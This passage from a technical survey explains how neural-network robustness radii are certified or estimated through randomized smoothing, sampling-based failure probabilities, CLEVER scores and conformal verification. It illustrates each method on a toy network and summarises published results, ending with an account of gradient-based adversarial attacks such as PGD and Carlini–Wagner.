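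Neural networks are not half-spaces, so the certified radius is smaller than the smoothed classifier's maximum safe radius. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at inputs it had classified correctly and certified. The attack found an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17 per cent of these inputs, and within twice the radius for 53 per cent. The certified radius was therefore more than half of the maximum safe radius for about half of the inputs.

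The theorem also has a Lipschitz form. As a function of x, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network, and dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives R. The bound 1/σ is known in advance, unlike the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network, so only p has to be found.

### The example network under noise

The example network predicts A wherever x1 ≤ 1/2, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1. Under normal noise, the two hidden inputs x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are independent, so the probability of A at (0, 0) has an exact formula:

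p = 1/4 + [Φ(1/(√2·σ)) − 1/2] + [Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1/2]².

The three terms cover the cases where neither ReLU is on, exactly one is on, and both are on.

| Noise σ | Probability of A | Certified ℓ2 radius | Maximum safe radius of the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.118 | 0.131 |
| 0.5 | 0.788 | 0.400 | 0.424 |
| 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.492 | 0.496 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999997 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

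The original network's radius is 0.5. At σ = 1 the certificate is less than a quarter of that, but it is only slightly loose, since the smoothed classifier's own radius is just 0.131. The noise has moved the decision boundary much closer to (0, 0), because many noisy copies land beyond the two slanted edges of A's region and the vote switches to B sooner. With little noise, almost all the copies that land in B have crossed the nearest edge, which is straight, so the half-space bound is nearly exact.

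Smoothing can also enlarge a radius. Suppose the network wrongly put every point within 0.01 of (0.1, 0) in class B. Its maximum safe radius would drop from 0.5 to 0.09. At σ = 0.25, however, fewer than one noisy copy in 1,000 lands in that disc, so the certified radius of the smoothed classifier falls only from 0.492 to 0.489. This certificate is correct for the smoothed classifier, but it gives no protection against the flaw if the original network is deployed instead.

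### Sampling and confidence

A large network has no formula for p, so the certificate relies on sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

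If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, slightly below the 2.33σ that p = 0.99 would give.

Even a unanimous vote cannot prove that p is 1. When all n copies agree, the lower bound at an error rate α is α^(1/n), which caps the radius at σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At 99.9 per cent confidence the cap rises very slowly:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius that sampling can certify |
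|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

On the example network, σ = 0.1 can therefore certify a radius of at most 0.38 with 100,000 copies, although the exact probability would certify 0.5. At σ = 0.25, sampling reduces the certified radius only slightly, and a typical run certifies 0.485. The best σ is close to 0.2, which certifies about 0.49. More noise moves the decision boundary too much, while the cap limits the radius if σ is much smaller.

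The 99.9 per cent confidence applies to each input separately. The procedure has at most a one in 1,000 chance of returning too large a radius, so 10,000 inputs could produce about ten wrong certificates. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more samples. The acceptable error rate depends on the use, but the extra sampling is modest. The number of copies needed for a given cap grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so going from one error in 1,000 to one in a million only doubles the number of copies. With 100,000 copies, the stricter confidence level lowers the cap from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the confidence level.

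The bigger drawback is the time that sampling takes. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Ordinary predictions also require a vote, but over fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images because no class was clearly ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent.

An attacker can exploit the classifier's option to abstain. Changing the input by almost the certified radius may leave the correct class only slightly ahead, and the classifier will then often abstain. The certificate doesn't prevent this, because it only protects against wrong answers.

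### Denoising before classifying

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a photograph with 150,528 values has an ℓ2 length of about 194. Within an ℓ2 radius of 1, an attacker can change one value over its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 grey levels each. A classifier trained on clean images does badly under this much noise, so its p is too low to certify anything.

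Cohen and colleagues trained the network on noisy images. Denoised smoothing, a method from 2020, instead removes the noise and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The theorem allows any function as the original classifier, so it also covers a denoiser followed by a classifier, with no separate proof for the denoiser. If the denoiser works badly, the votes are more divided and the certified radius shrinks.

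*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps. They are trained on noisy images of the form √α_t·x + √(1 − α_t)·noise, where x is a clean image and α_t falls as the step number t rises. To apply one to smoothing, the program picks the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, and uses the model to estimate the clean image.

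A single denoising step worked better than the usual long sequence. It also takes hundreds of times less computation, which matters because each certificate needs thousands of noisy copies of the image. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the first step uses all the information in the noisy image, and that each further step adds fresh noise, which can only lose some of that information.

Combining a ready-made denoiser of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 57 to 71.1 per cent. At a radius of 3, the method's certified accuracy was 13.1 per cent, below the earlier best of 23.4 per cent.

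Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace part of the loss to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The cleaned image equals the original plus σ times that error, so the classifier receives increasingly unfamiliar images as σ grows. Their method searches for noise that makes the cleaned image hardest to classify and trains the classifier on the resulting images.

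| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 500 |
| Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 1,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 100 |

The last row's figures come from only 100 images, so their margin of error is about nine percentage points, and the lead at a radius of 0.5 could be chance. The gains at larger radii are harder to attribute to chance. The papers report the best noise level for each radius, so each row also combines several classifiers, and no single classifier reaches all the figures in its row.

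Smoothing still certifies a much larger share of large images than deterministic methods do. The two-billion-parameter 1-Lipschitz network described earlier certified 22.4 per cent of ImageNet at a radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 41 per cent. The 2022 smoothed classifier certified 54.3 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 77.1 per cent, but it needed 10,000 evaluations per image compared with one for the 1-Lipschitz network.

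Some diffusion-based methods need far more computation. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, measured 52 minutes per ImageNet photograph for DensePure, which runs many denoising steps and takes a vote over the results. Their method trains one network to represent an image the same way at every noise level, so that it can denoise and classify in a single pass. Compared with the 2022 method, it raised ImageNet certified accuracy by an average of 5.3 per cent and cut the computation needed for inference by a factor of 85.

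### A different noise level for each input

Every choice of σ favours some radii over others. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies, a diffusion-based classifier with σ = 0.25 was 86.6 per cent accurate on clean images but certified no images at a radius of 1, because its cap was 0.80. With σ = 1, the same classifier certified 19.3 per cent of images at that radius, but its clean accuracy fell to 48 per cent.

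Choosing the best σ for each input breaks the proof, because a slightly changed input might get a different σ, and its votes would then come from a different smoothed classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region, and uses a second round of smoothing to ensure that it is. One smoothed network selects σ and gives a radius within which σ cannot change. Another then classifies the image with that σ and gives its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and each round uses half of the permitted error rate. Sun and colleagues also formalised their proofs in Lean.

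After some retraining, the combined classifier certified 57.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 and 17.8 per cent at 1.25. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

On ImageNet, the case for the adaptive classifier is weaker. It certified 60.6 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 48 per cent at 1, ahead of an earlier method that also adapts the noise. But the plain classifier with σ = 0.5 certified 64.4 and 52.4 per cent, and the two classifiers' clean accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other. The adaptive classifier did better only at radii beyond the largest the plain one can certify.

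*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts to the input during denoising. It treats the diffusion model's steps as a long series of noisy measurements of the image, each of which can depend on earlier results. It then uses differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output can reveal about its input, to bound the total effect of a small change to the image. The method improved both clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

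### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink in high dimension

An ℓ∞ change of size ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, where d is the number of input values. A certified ℓ2 radius R therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 protects against ℓ∞ changes of only 0.66/255.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing compares well with deterministic methods at small ℓ∞ radii but poorly at larger ones. After retraining their classifier, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 65.5 per cent of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Because each image has 3,072 values, that radius covers ℓ∞ changes up to 2.3/255. The best deterministic result at 2/255 is roughly the same, 65.1 per cent, although the smoothed classifier was much larger and was trained on extra images. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best method in Sun and colleagues' table certified 8.8 per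 cent of images at 1.75, while deterministic methods reach about 40 per cent at 8/255.

Three papers from 2020 showed that no noise can avoid the factor of √d in ℓ∞ certificates based only on class probabilities, although researchers had hoped that another kind of noise would suit ℓ∞ distance better.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each input value from one symmetric, continuous distribution. The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the input values. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel, while a change of ε in every value shifts the sum by εd. An ε of about σ/√d is enough to move the sum by one standard deviation and change the vote. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01,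 the theorem limits the certifiable ℓ∞ radius to 7.1σ/√d. Normal noise already certifies 2.3σ/√d, so other noise of this type could improve the radius by a factor of about three at most. Uniform noise between −b and b does much worse in high dimension, with an ℓ∞ radius below 2b/d.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) dropped the assumption of independence. For a guarantee to hold for every classifier, no shift within the radius can change the noise distribution much, since otherwise some classifier could detect the shift. The paper proved that, for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the variance of the noise must then grow in proportion to d in at least 99 per cent of the input values. Pixel values have a fixed range, so as d grows the noise eventually obscures the image. To certify 8/255 on an ImageNet photograph with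 normal noise and p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, more than five times the full range of a pixel.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, allowed the noise distribution to vary from input to input. They assumed only that two inputs far enough apart stay distinguishable after smoothing, which any useful classifier needs. The limit of order 1/√d still holds for ℓ∞ distance, and normal noise reaches it up to a constant factor. But the shape of the noise matters for ℓ1 distance. At an ℓ1 radius of 4, uniform noise certified 25 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 14 per cent for the best earlier method, which used Laplace noise.

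These results describe how the noise grows relative to the radius, but larger images can sometimes tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a photograph becomes a block of 16 equal pixels, averaging each block cuts the noise by a factor of four. The classifier can then tolerate four times the σ, which exactly offsets the fourfold increase in √d. The ℓ∞ radius shrinks when the added pixels carry detail that the classifier needs, because averaging would destroy that detail.

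The theorems also do not rule out certificates that use more than the class probabilities. Yang, Duan and colleagues cite a 2019 algorithm by Dvijotham and others that measures many statistics of the original classifier's output under noise. It certifies larger radii but is about 100 times slower. They also note that their theorem covers only two classes. Current methods for more classes use only the top two, so the limit applies to them too, but a method that used all the classes together might avoid it.

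### Certifying with fewer samples

Many inputs can be certified with fewer than 100,000 copies. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the required radius is also 0.5, so that p must be at least 0.841. If the first 40 copies all agree, p meets this threshold with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the true p is 0.85, it takes about 16,000 copies to tell it apart from 0.841. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that use fewer copies for easy inputs and more for ambiguous ones. The confidence calculation must allow for early stopping, because a program that keeps checking until it gets a favourable count will be wrong too often. Other methods reuse results from a related classifier, such as an earlier version of the same network. Both approaches reduce the average amount of computation, but each new input still needs its own noisy copies.

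*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces part of the sampling with a calculation. It approximates the network near the input with a linear function, for which a formula gives the effect of Gaussian noise. This made certification nearly ten times faster and raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, a linear approximation doesn't bound the network's behaviour, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the method accounts for the approximation error.

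*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives up some rigour for a much larger reduction in computation. After a one-off calibration, its method uses one evaluation to decide whether to certify an input, where ordinary smoothing used 1,950. The prediction still takes 50 votes, so the total falls from 2,000 evaluations to 51. The guarantee is marginal, meaning it limits the error rate over inputs drawn at random from the same source as the calibration data, but not the chance of error on any particular input. Most of the wrong certificates could therefore fall on one unusual kind of image.

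## What can random sampling say about the radius?

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to get a worst-case guarantee for a different classifier. Sampling can also test the original network directly. A program adds random perturbations to an input, runs the network on each result and counts how often the class changes. This works on any network that can be run, however large. Each perturbation that changes the class gives an attack radius. If none do, adversarial examples are probably rare, but one may still lie very close to the input.

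### Failure probability

Let δ be a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as the uniform distribution over all perturbations of size up to r. The failure probability at an input x is

q = P(m(x + δ) < 0),

the chance that such a perturbation changes the class. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed it as a measure of robustness. Later work calls a network probabilistically robust at x if q is no higher than a chosen tolerance.

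If each sample fails with probability q, the chance that n independent samples produce no failure is (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). If q is at least 3/n, this chance is at most e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so n samples without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that q is below about 3/n. At that confidence, it takes about 300 samples without a failure to show that q is below 1 per cent, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. For 99.9 per cent confidence, the bound is about 6.9/n. The size of the network affects only how long each sample takes.

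These guarantees are often called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to the tolerated share of failures and "probably" to the confidence level. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object that a probability about a probability is hard to interpret, and that the tolerance and the confidence level each need a justification. They propose a measure based on hypothesis testing instead.

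### Few failures can still mean a small radius

Sampling easily finds the decision boundary in the example network. The table gives the share of the ℓ∞ box around (0, 0) that falls in class B, and the number of uniform samples needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure.

| Half-width of the box | Share that fails | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | no failure exists |
| 0.501 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
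| 0.51 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.6 | 9% | 32 |

With only two inputs, a box slightly larger than the safe one already has a noticeable share of failures. This is not true in high dimension. Take an image with n input values and a flat decision boundary at an ℓ2 distance R, and draw samples uniformly from a ball of radius kR around the image. The failing part of the ball is the cap beyond the boundary. The cap fits inside a smaller ball, centred on the nearest boundary point, whose radius is √(1 − 1/k²) times that of the large one. Volume grows as the n-th power of the radius, so the failing share is at most

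(1 − 1/k²)^(n/2), which is below e^(−n/(2k²)).

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a ball of twice the safe radius, this is e⁻³⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. No feasible number of samples would include a failure, although there is an adversarial example only half the ball's radius from the image.

The share is so small because a random perturbation spreads its length over all 3,072 directions, and typically only about 1/55 of that length points towards the boundary. For 1 per cent of samples to fail, the ball's radius must be about 24 times the safe radius. If 300 samples from a ball produce no failure, the maximum safe radius could still be about 1/24 of the ball's radius.

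For ℓ∞ distance, the share of points that fail in a box with twice the safe half-width depends on how many input values affect the decision. If only one does, a quarter of the points fail. If all 3,072 matter equally, random increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the failing share is again below e⁻³⁸⁴.

The failure probability can fall as the radius grows. The flawed example network from the discussion of smoothing has a tiny disc of class B near the input and a maximum safe radius of 0.09. In a box of half-width 0.11, 0.65 per cent of points fail, but in a box of half-width 0.4 only 0.05 per cent do, because the flaw takes up a smaller share of the larger box. A binary search for the radius at which the failure probability crosses some tolerance can therefore give a misleading answer.

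### Reaching rare failures in stages

Plain sampling needs millions of runs to find a one-in-a-million failure. Webb and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting, a method from 1951 for estimating how many particles pass through a material. It expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones:

1. Draw N perturbed inputs from the stated distribution and rank them by margin.
2. Set a level so that the tenth of the points with the lowest margins lie below it, and discard the rest.
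3. Copy the remaining points at random until there are N again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it above the level.
4. Rank the new points and repeat with a lower level. Each round multiplies the estimate by 1/10.
5. When the level reaches zero, multiply by the share of points that have failed. If the estimate drops below a preset threshold first, stop and return zero.

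In the example network, 0.2 per cent of the box of half-width 0.502 fails. A tenth of the points have margins below about 0.18, and a tenth of those have margins below about 0.016. A fifth of the points in this last group fail, so the estimated failing fraction is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

Webb and colleagues compared splitting with formal verification on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already found counterexamples in 172 of 500 cases and proved the other 328 safe. Plain sampling, with ten billion draws per case, missed the counterexamples in eight of the 172. Splitting, with 10,000 points, found counterexamples in all 172 and correctly returned zero for the 328 safe cases. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

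The method also worked on a DenseNet (a deep convolutional network) with about two million parameters. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, and the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

Another test tracked 50 MNIST images while a network was trained to be provably robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The failure probability at a radius of 0.2 fell during training. At 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the data, so training for the small radius was making the network less robust at the larger one. The verifier used in training could not check radii of 0.2 and 0.3 because it ran out of memory.

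An estimate of zero is weaker evidence than the 3/n bound because it has no stated confidence. The copied points are not independent, and selection by margin can draw them away from a small pocket of failures surrounded by high margins. The result also depends on the threshold, which in the MNIST test was e⁻²⁵⁰, far larger than the failing share beyond the flat boundary described above. The method would therefore return zero there even though an adversarial example lay at half the radius. With a lower threshold it might find the boundary, because the falling margin guides the points towards it, but this would take at least 167 rounds.

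### Estimating the steepest slope

Sampling can also be used to estimate a radius. The margin divided by a Lipschitz constant is a lower bound on the maximum safe radius, and the constant only has to cover slopes near the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate this local constant from random samples. They call the result the CLEVER score, and compute it as follows:

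1. Choose random points within a distance of 5 of the input, and compute the size of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Do this in 500 batches of 1,024 points, and keep the largest value from each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 values. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the steepest slope, L.
4. Return m(x)/L, or 5 if that is smaller.

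The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family suits quantities with an upper limit, such as the slopes of a network with a finite Lipschitz constant.

On the example network, the method gives the exact radius. The largest slope is 2 in practically every batch, so the score is 1/2.

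The score is less reliable on large networks. The table shows ℓ2 results for 100 ImageNet photographs, where the attack had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Network | Mean CLEVER score | Mean attack radius | Images with a score above the attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |

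A score above the attack radius cannot be a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. Weng and colleagues report that the excess was usually small and that the reverse Weibull fit passed a statistical test for almost every image. But a good fit to the sampled slopes cannot rule out a steeper region that no sample reached. Such regions are likely because, in 150,528 dimensions, nearly all of a ball of radius 5 lies very close to its surface, while the attacks succeeded at a distance of about 0.6. The method therefore almost never sampled slopes between the image and the adversarial example.

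Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised a more basic objection: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds every input value before it reaches the network, so the output changes only in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In the example network, rounding each input up to the next hundredth leaves the maximum safe radius at 1/2, but CLEVER returns its largest possible score, 5, because every sampled gradient is zero.

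CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, which makes the constant finite but is so narrow that samples almost always miss it. He added that ordinary rounding errors can have the same effect. For example, if a network's units saturate, their gradients may round to exactly zero. A user can't tell from CLEVER's output whether the network is robust or the measurement failed. This weakness, known as gradient masking, also affects many attacks.

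Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is meant for designers who can see how their network works. Such a designer can compute gradients as if the rounding step left its input unchanged. In the example network, this restores the slope of 2 and the score of 1/2. They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet, where the mean score against the runner-up class was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarser colour values and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking the gradients no longer raised the score.

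They also introduced a second version of the score, based on the margin's curvature, but it was not consistently better. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it gave a higher score than the original for 82 per cent of images when measured against the runner-up class, and for only 24 per cent when measured against a random class.

The reply works only for masking that the designer knows about, and the estimate is still not a bound. Inception-v3 had no added rounding step, yet its scores were too high for up to a quarter of the images.

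### Conformal verification

Some applications require knowing how far many outputs can move at once. A segmentation network, for example, assigns a class to every pixel, to mark the lungs in an X-ray or the road in a street scene. Checking the pixels separately gives a weak result because their failure probabilities add up. If each of 100,000 pixels has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the upper bound on the probability that at least one fails is 100, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

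Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, instead use conformal inference, which needs only one score for the whole output:

1. Draw m perturbed inputs from a stated distribution and run the network on each.
2. Give each result a score that measures how far the output lies from a reference.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the limit.

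With confidence 1 − B, a new perturbation from the same distribution then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − ε. Here B is the probability that a beta-distributed number with parameters k and m + 1 − k is below 1 − ε.

If the limit is the largest score, then k = m and B = (1 − ε)^m, which gives the 3/n bound again. With this limit, covering 99 per cent of perturbations at 95 per cent confidence takes 299 samples. Using the second-largest score takes 473 samples, but one extreme result no longer determines the limit.

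The simplest version encloses the outputs in a box, which is very loose when the network has many outputs. Hashemi and colleagues get a tighter set by using a simpler stand-in for the network, whose possible outputs are known exactly. They use conformal inference only to bound the difference between the two, which is usually much smaller than the outputs, and enlarge the stand-in's output set by that bound.

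An earlier version trained a small ReLU network as the stand-in, but training and verifying it became infeasible when many pixels could change. The 2025 version needs no second network. It takes the smallest convex region around a set of sampled outputs and moves any output outside that region back into it. The difference is then the distance the output moved.

The output set estimated by random sampling looks like the set an ordinary verifier returns, but it can miss a fraction ε of the outputs. An adversarial example's output can be among those missed, however close the example is to the original image.

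The verification program NNV used this conformal method alongside its sound methods at VNN-COMP 2025. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the conformal method handles larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV settled 1,101 questions, with no answers counted as incorrect, and came fifth of seven. The results do not separate its conformal answers from its proofs, so they don't show how reliable the conformal method was.

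SobolBox, another program in the contest, relied on sampling throughout. It spread its samples evenly over the input region and then improved the most extreme ones by local search. Its description calls its "safe" answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers accepted 1,122 of these answers and counted 55 of the program's results as incorrect. They also scored the contest under a looser rule, which accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. Under that rule, they accepted only 740 of the "safe" answers and counted 437 results as incorrect. Sampling was therefore especially unreliable where the true answer was very close to the limit.

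*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) describes the program's latest version, which offers the conformal mode for problems that its sound methods cannot handle. The mode's computing time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, whatever the network's design.

### Sampling images instead of perturbations

The same statistics can extend proved radii to new images. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, uses a verifier to find the radius of each image in a random sample. It then estimates the radius that a large share of correctly classified images, typically 95 per cent, reach. This radius is the robustness margin, which despite its name is not a difference between class scores.

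Suppose a verifier has certified a radius for each of 59 randomly chosen images. We can then be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of images from the same source have a maximum safe radius at least as large as the smallest certified radius. Each certified radius holds for every perturbation within it, including those an adversary would choose, so only the step from the sample to new images is statistical.

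Kielhöfer and colleagues compared two ways of computing the confidence limits. One makes no assumption about how the radii are distributed, and needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably. The other assumes the log-normal pattern described earlier and needed about 100 images, but its limits can be wrong for networks whose radii don't follow it.

### When the noise distribution is unknown

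A failure probability depends on the distribution of the perturbations, which is rarely known. Researchers usually assume uniform or normal noise, but real camera noise may be stronger in dark parts of an image, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers a set of possible distributions and uses the one with the highest failure probability. Suppose each input of the example network can change by at most 0.6. Under uniform noise over the whole box, the network fails 9 per cent of the time. If a faulty sensor instead shifts each input by an unknown constant of up to 0.5 and adds uniform noise of up to 0.1, the worst shift, 0.5 in both inputs, raises the failure probability to 62.5 per cent. If any distribution is allowed, the worst one puts all its probability on a single adversarial example,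 so the network fails every time.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for any set of distributions that includes the assumed one, the worst-case failure probability is at least as high as the probability under the assumed distribution. If the set includes every distribution within the radius, the worst-case probability is zero only if there is no adversarial example within that radius. The choice of set thus determines where the result lies between ordinary probabilistic robustness and a check on the maximum safe radius.

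One way to find a noise distribution that makes the network fail often is to train a mixture of several normal distributions to make the network's margins as small as possible. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the trained mixtures gave higher failure probabilities than the usual choices of noise. The true worst-case probability could be higher still, because the search covers only mixtures of a limited size and may miss the worst of them.

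### Training against random noise

A network that only has to withstand random noise could be trained on random noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with adversarial training, using 229 networks of ten designs trained on seven image datasets with 13 training methods. Some methods added random noise to the training images. Others drew many noisy copies of each image and focused training on those with the highest losses.

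In most cases, adversarial training gave better results against both attacks and random noise. Training on random noise improved resistance to it but helped much less against attacks. A likely reason is that adversarial training moves the nearest parts of the decision boundary away from the image, which also removes many random failures. Random training samples almost never reach the rare directions that an attack exploits.

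The methods designed for random noise kept more accuracy on unaltered images, and their performance dropped less between training images and new ones. A hybrid method had much of the benefit of both approaches but took longer to train. For each image, it looks for an adversarial example surrounded by the largest possible region of other adversarial examples, and trains on that.

### When random noise is the main hazard

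Webb and colleagues argue that most applications don't need a proof that no adversarial example exists. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. It will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, and it is probably too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the network is safe enough to use, and knowing how often it fails helps with that decision.

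The maximum safe radius does not measure how likely a network is to fail under random noise. Two networks can have the same radius at an input even if one fails at a single isolated point just beyond that radius and the other fails almost everywhere beyond it. The first has a far lower probability of failure under random noise, but a verifier finds a counterexample for both and reports both as unsafe.

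The acceptable failure probability depends on how often the system runs. At a half-width of 0.4, the flawed example network fails on about one random perturbation in 2,000. If a camera supplied 30 frames a second with independent noise of this kind, the network would make an error about once a minute. Noise in successive frames is often correlated, so real errors might come in long runs with longer gaps between them, which could be more dangerous than isolated errors.

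The argument depends on the disturbances being random. Wang and colleagues extend it to unsophisticated attackers who try random noise, since their chance of success on each attempt is the failure probability. Webb and colleagues accept that against a capable adversary, the distance to the nearest adversarial example may matter more than how common such examples are. Their method may miss that nearest example if it lies in a region whose probability is below the stopping threshold.

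## How close do adversarial attacks come to the true radius?

A random perturbation almost never points towards the nearest part of the decision boundary. An adversarial attack uses the network's gradient to choose a direction, so it can find adversarial examples that random sampling would miss. The distance from the input to any such example is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius.

On small networks, where a solver can compute the exact radius, the best attacks overestimate it by only a few per cent on average, but by far more on some images. On large networks the exact radius is unknown, and many defences have looked robust only because the attacks used against them were too weak.

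### Attacks at a fixed radius

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for an adversarial example within a chosen radius r:

1. Start at the input, or at a random point within r of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values.
3. Move every input value by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value, and return to step 2.

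For ℓ∞ distance, one round is x′ ← clip(x′ + η·sign(∇loss(x′))), where "clip" stands for step 4. For ℓ2 distance, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single large step.

Each round of PGD needs one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Training uses the same two operations, so PGD can run on practically any network that can be trained with gradients. A hundred rounds from each of ten starting points take 1,000 passes in each direction, whatever the number of ReLUs. A larger network makes each pass slower, but the attack never has to split the problem into cases.

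On the example network, the attack's result depends on where it starts. In a box whose half-width r is slightly above 1/2, an attack that starts where both ReLUs are on moves right until x1 = r. If it starts where only one is on, it moves to the corner (r, r) or (r, −r). The margin at all these end points is 1 − 2r, the lowest value in the box, so the attack succeeds as soon as r exceeds 1/2. It therefore gives the exact radius from starting points in three quarters of the box.

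In the remaining quarter, on the left, both ReLUs are off, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there never moves. The input (0, 0) lies on the kinks of both ReLUs. If the software sets a ReLU's slope at zero to 0, as is common, an attack that starts from the input will fail at every radius. Five random starts almost always avoid this problem, since all five land in the left-hand quarter only about once in 1,000 attempts.

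### Attacks that minimise the distance

PGD gives a radius only after a search over several values of r. Minimum-distance attacks look for the closest adversarial example directly. The best known is the Carlini–Wagner attack of 2017, which uses gradient descent to minimise

‖x′ − x‖ + c·max(m(x′), 0).

The second term is a penalty that disappears once the input reaches the decision boundary. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty, and the attack tries several values. In the right-hand part of the example network, a step of length t to the right increases the distance by t and reduces the weighted penalty by 2ct. The attack therefore moves to the boundary at x1 = 1/2 if c is above 1/2, and back towards the input if c is smaller. Repeating the run for different values of c makes this attack slow.

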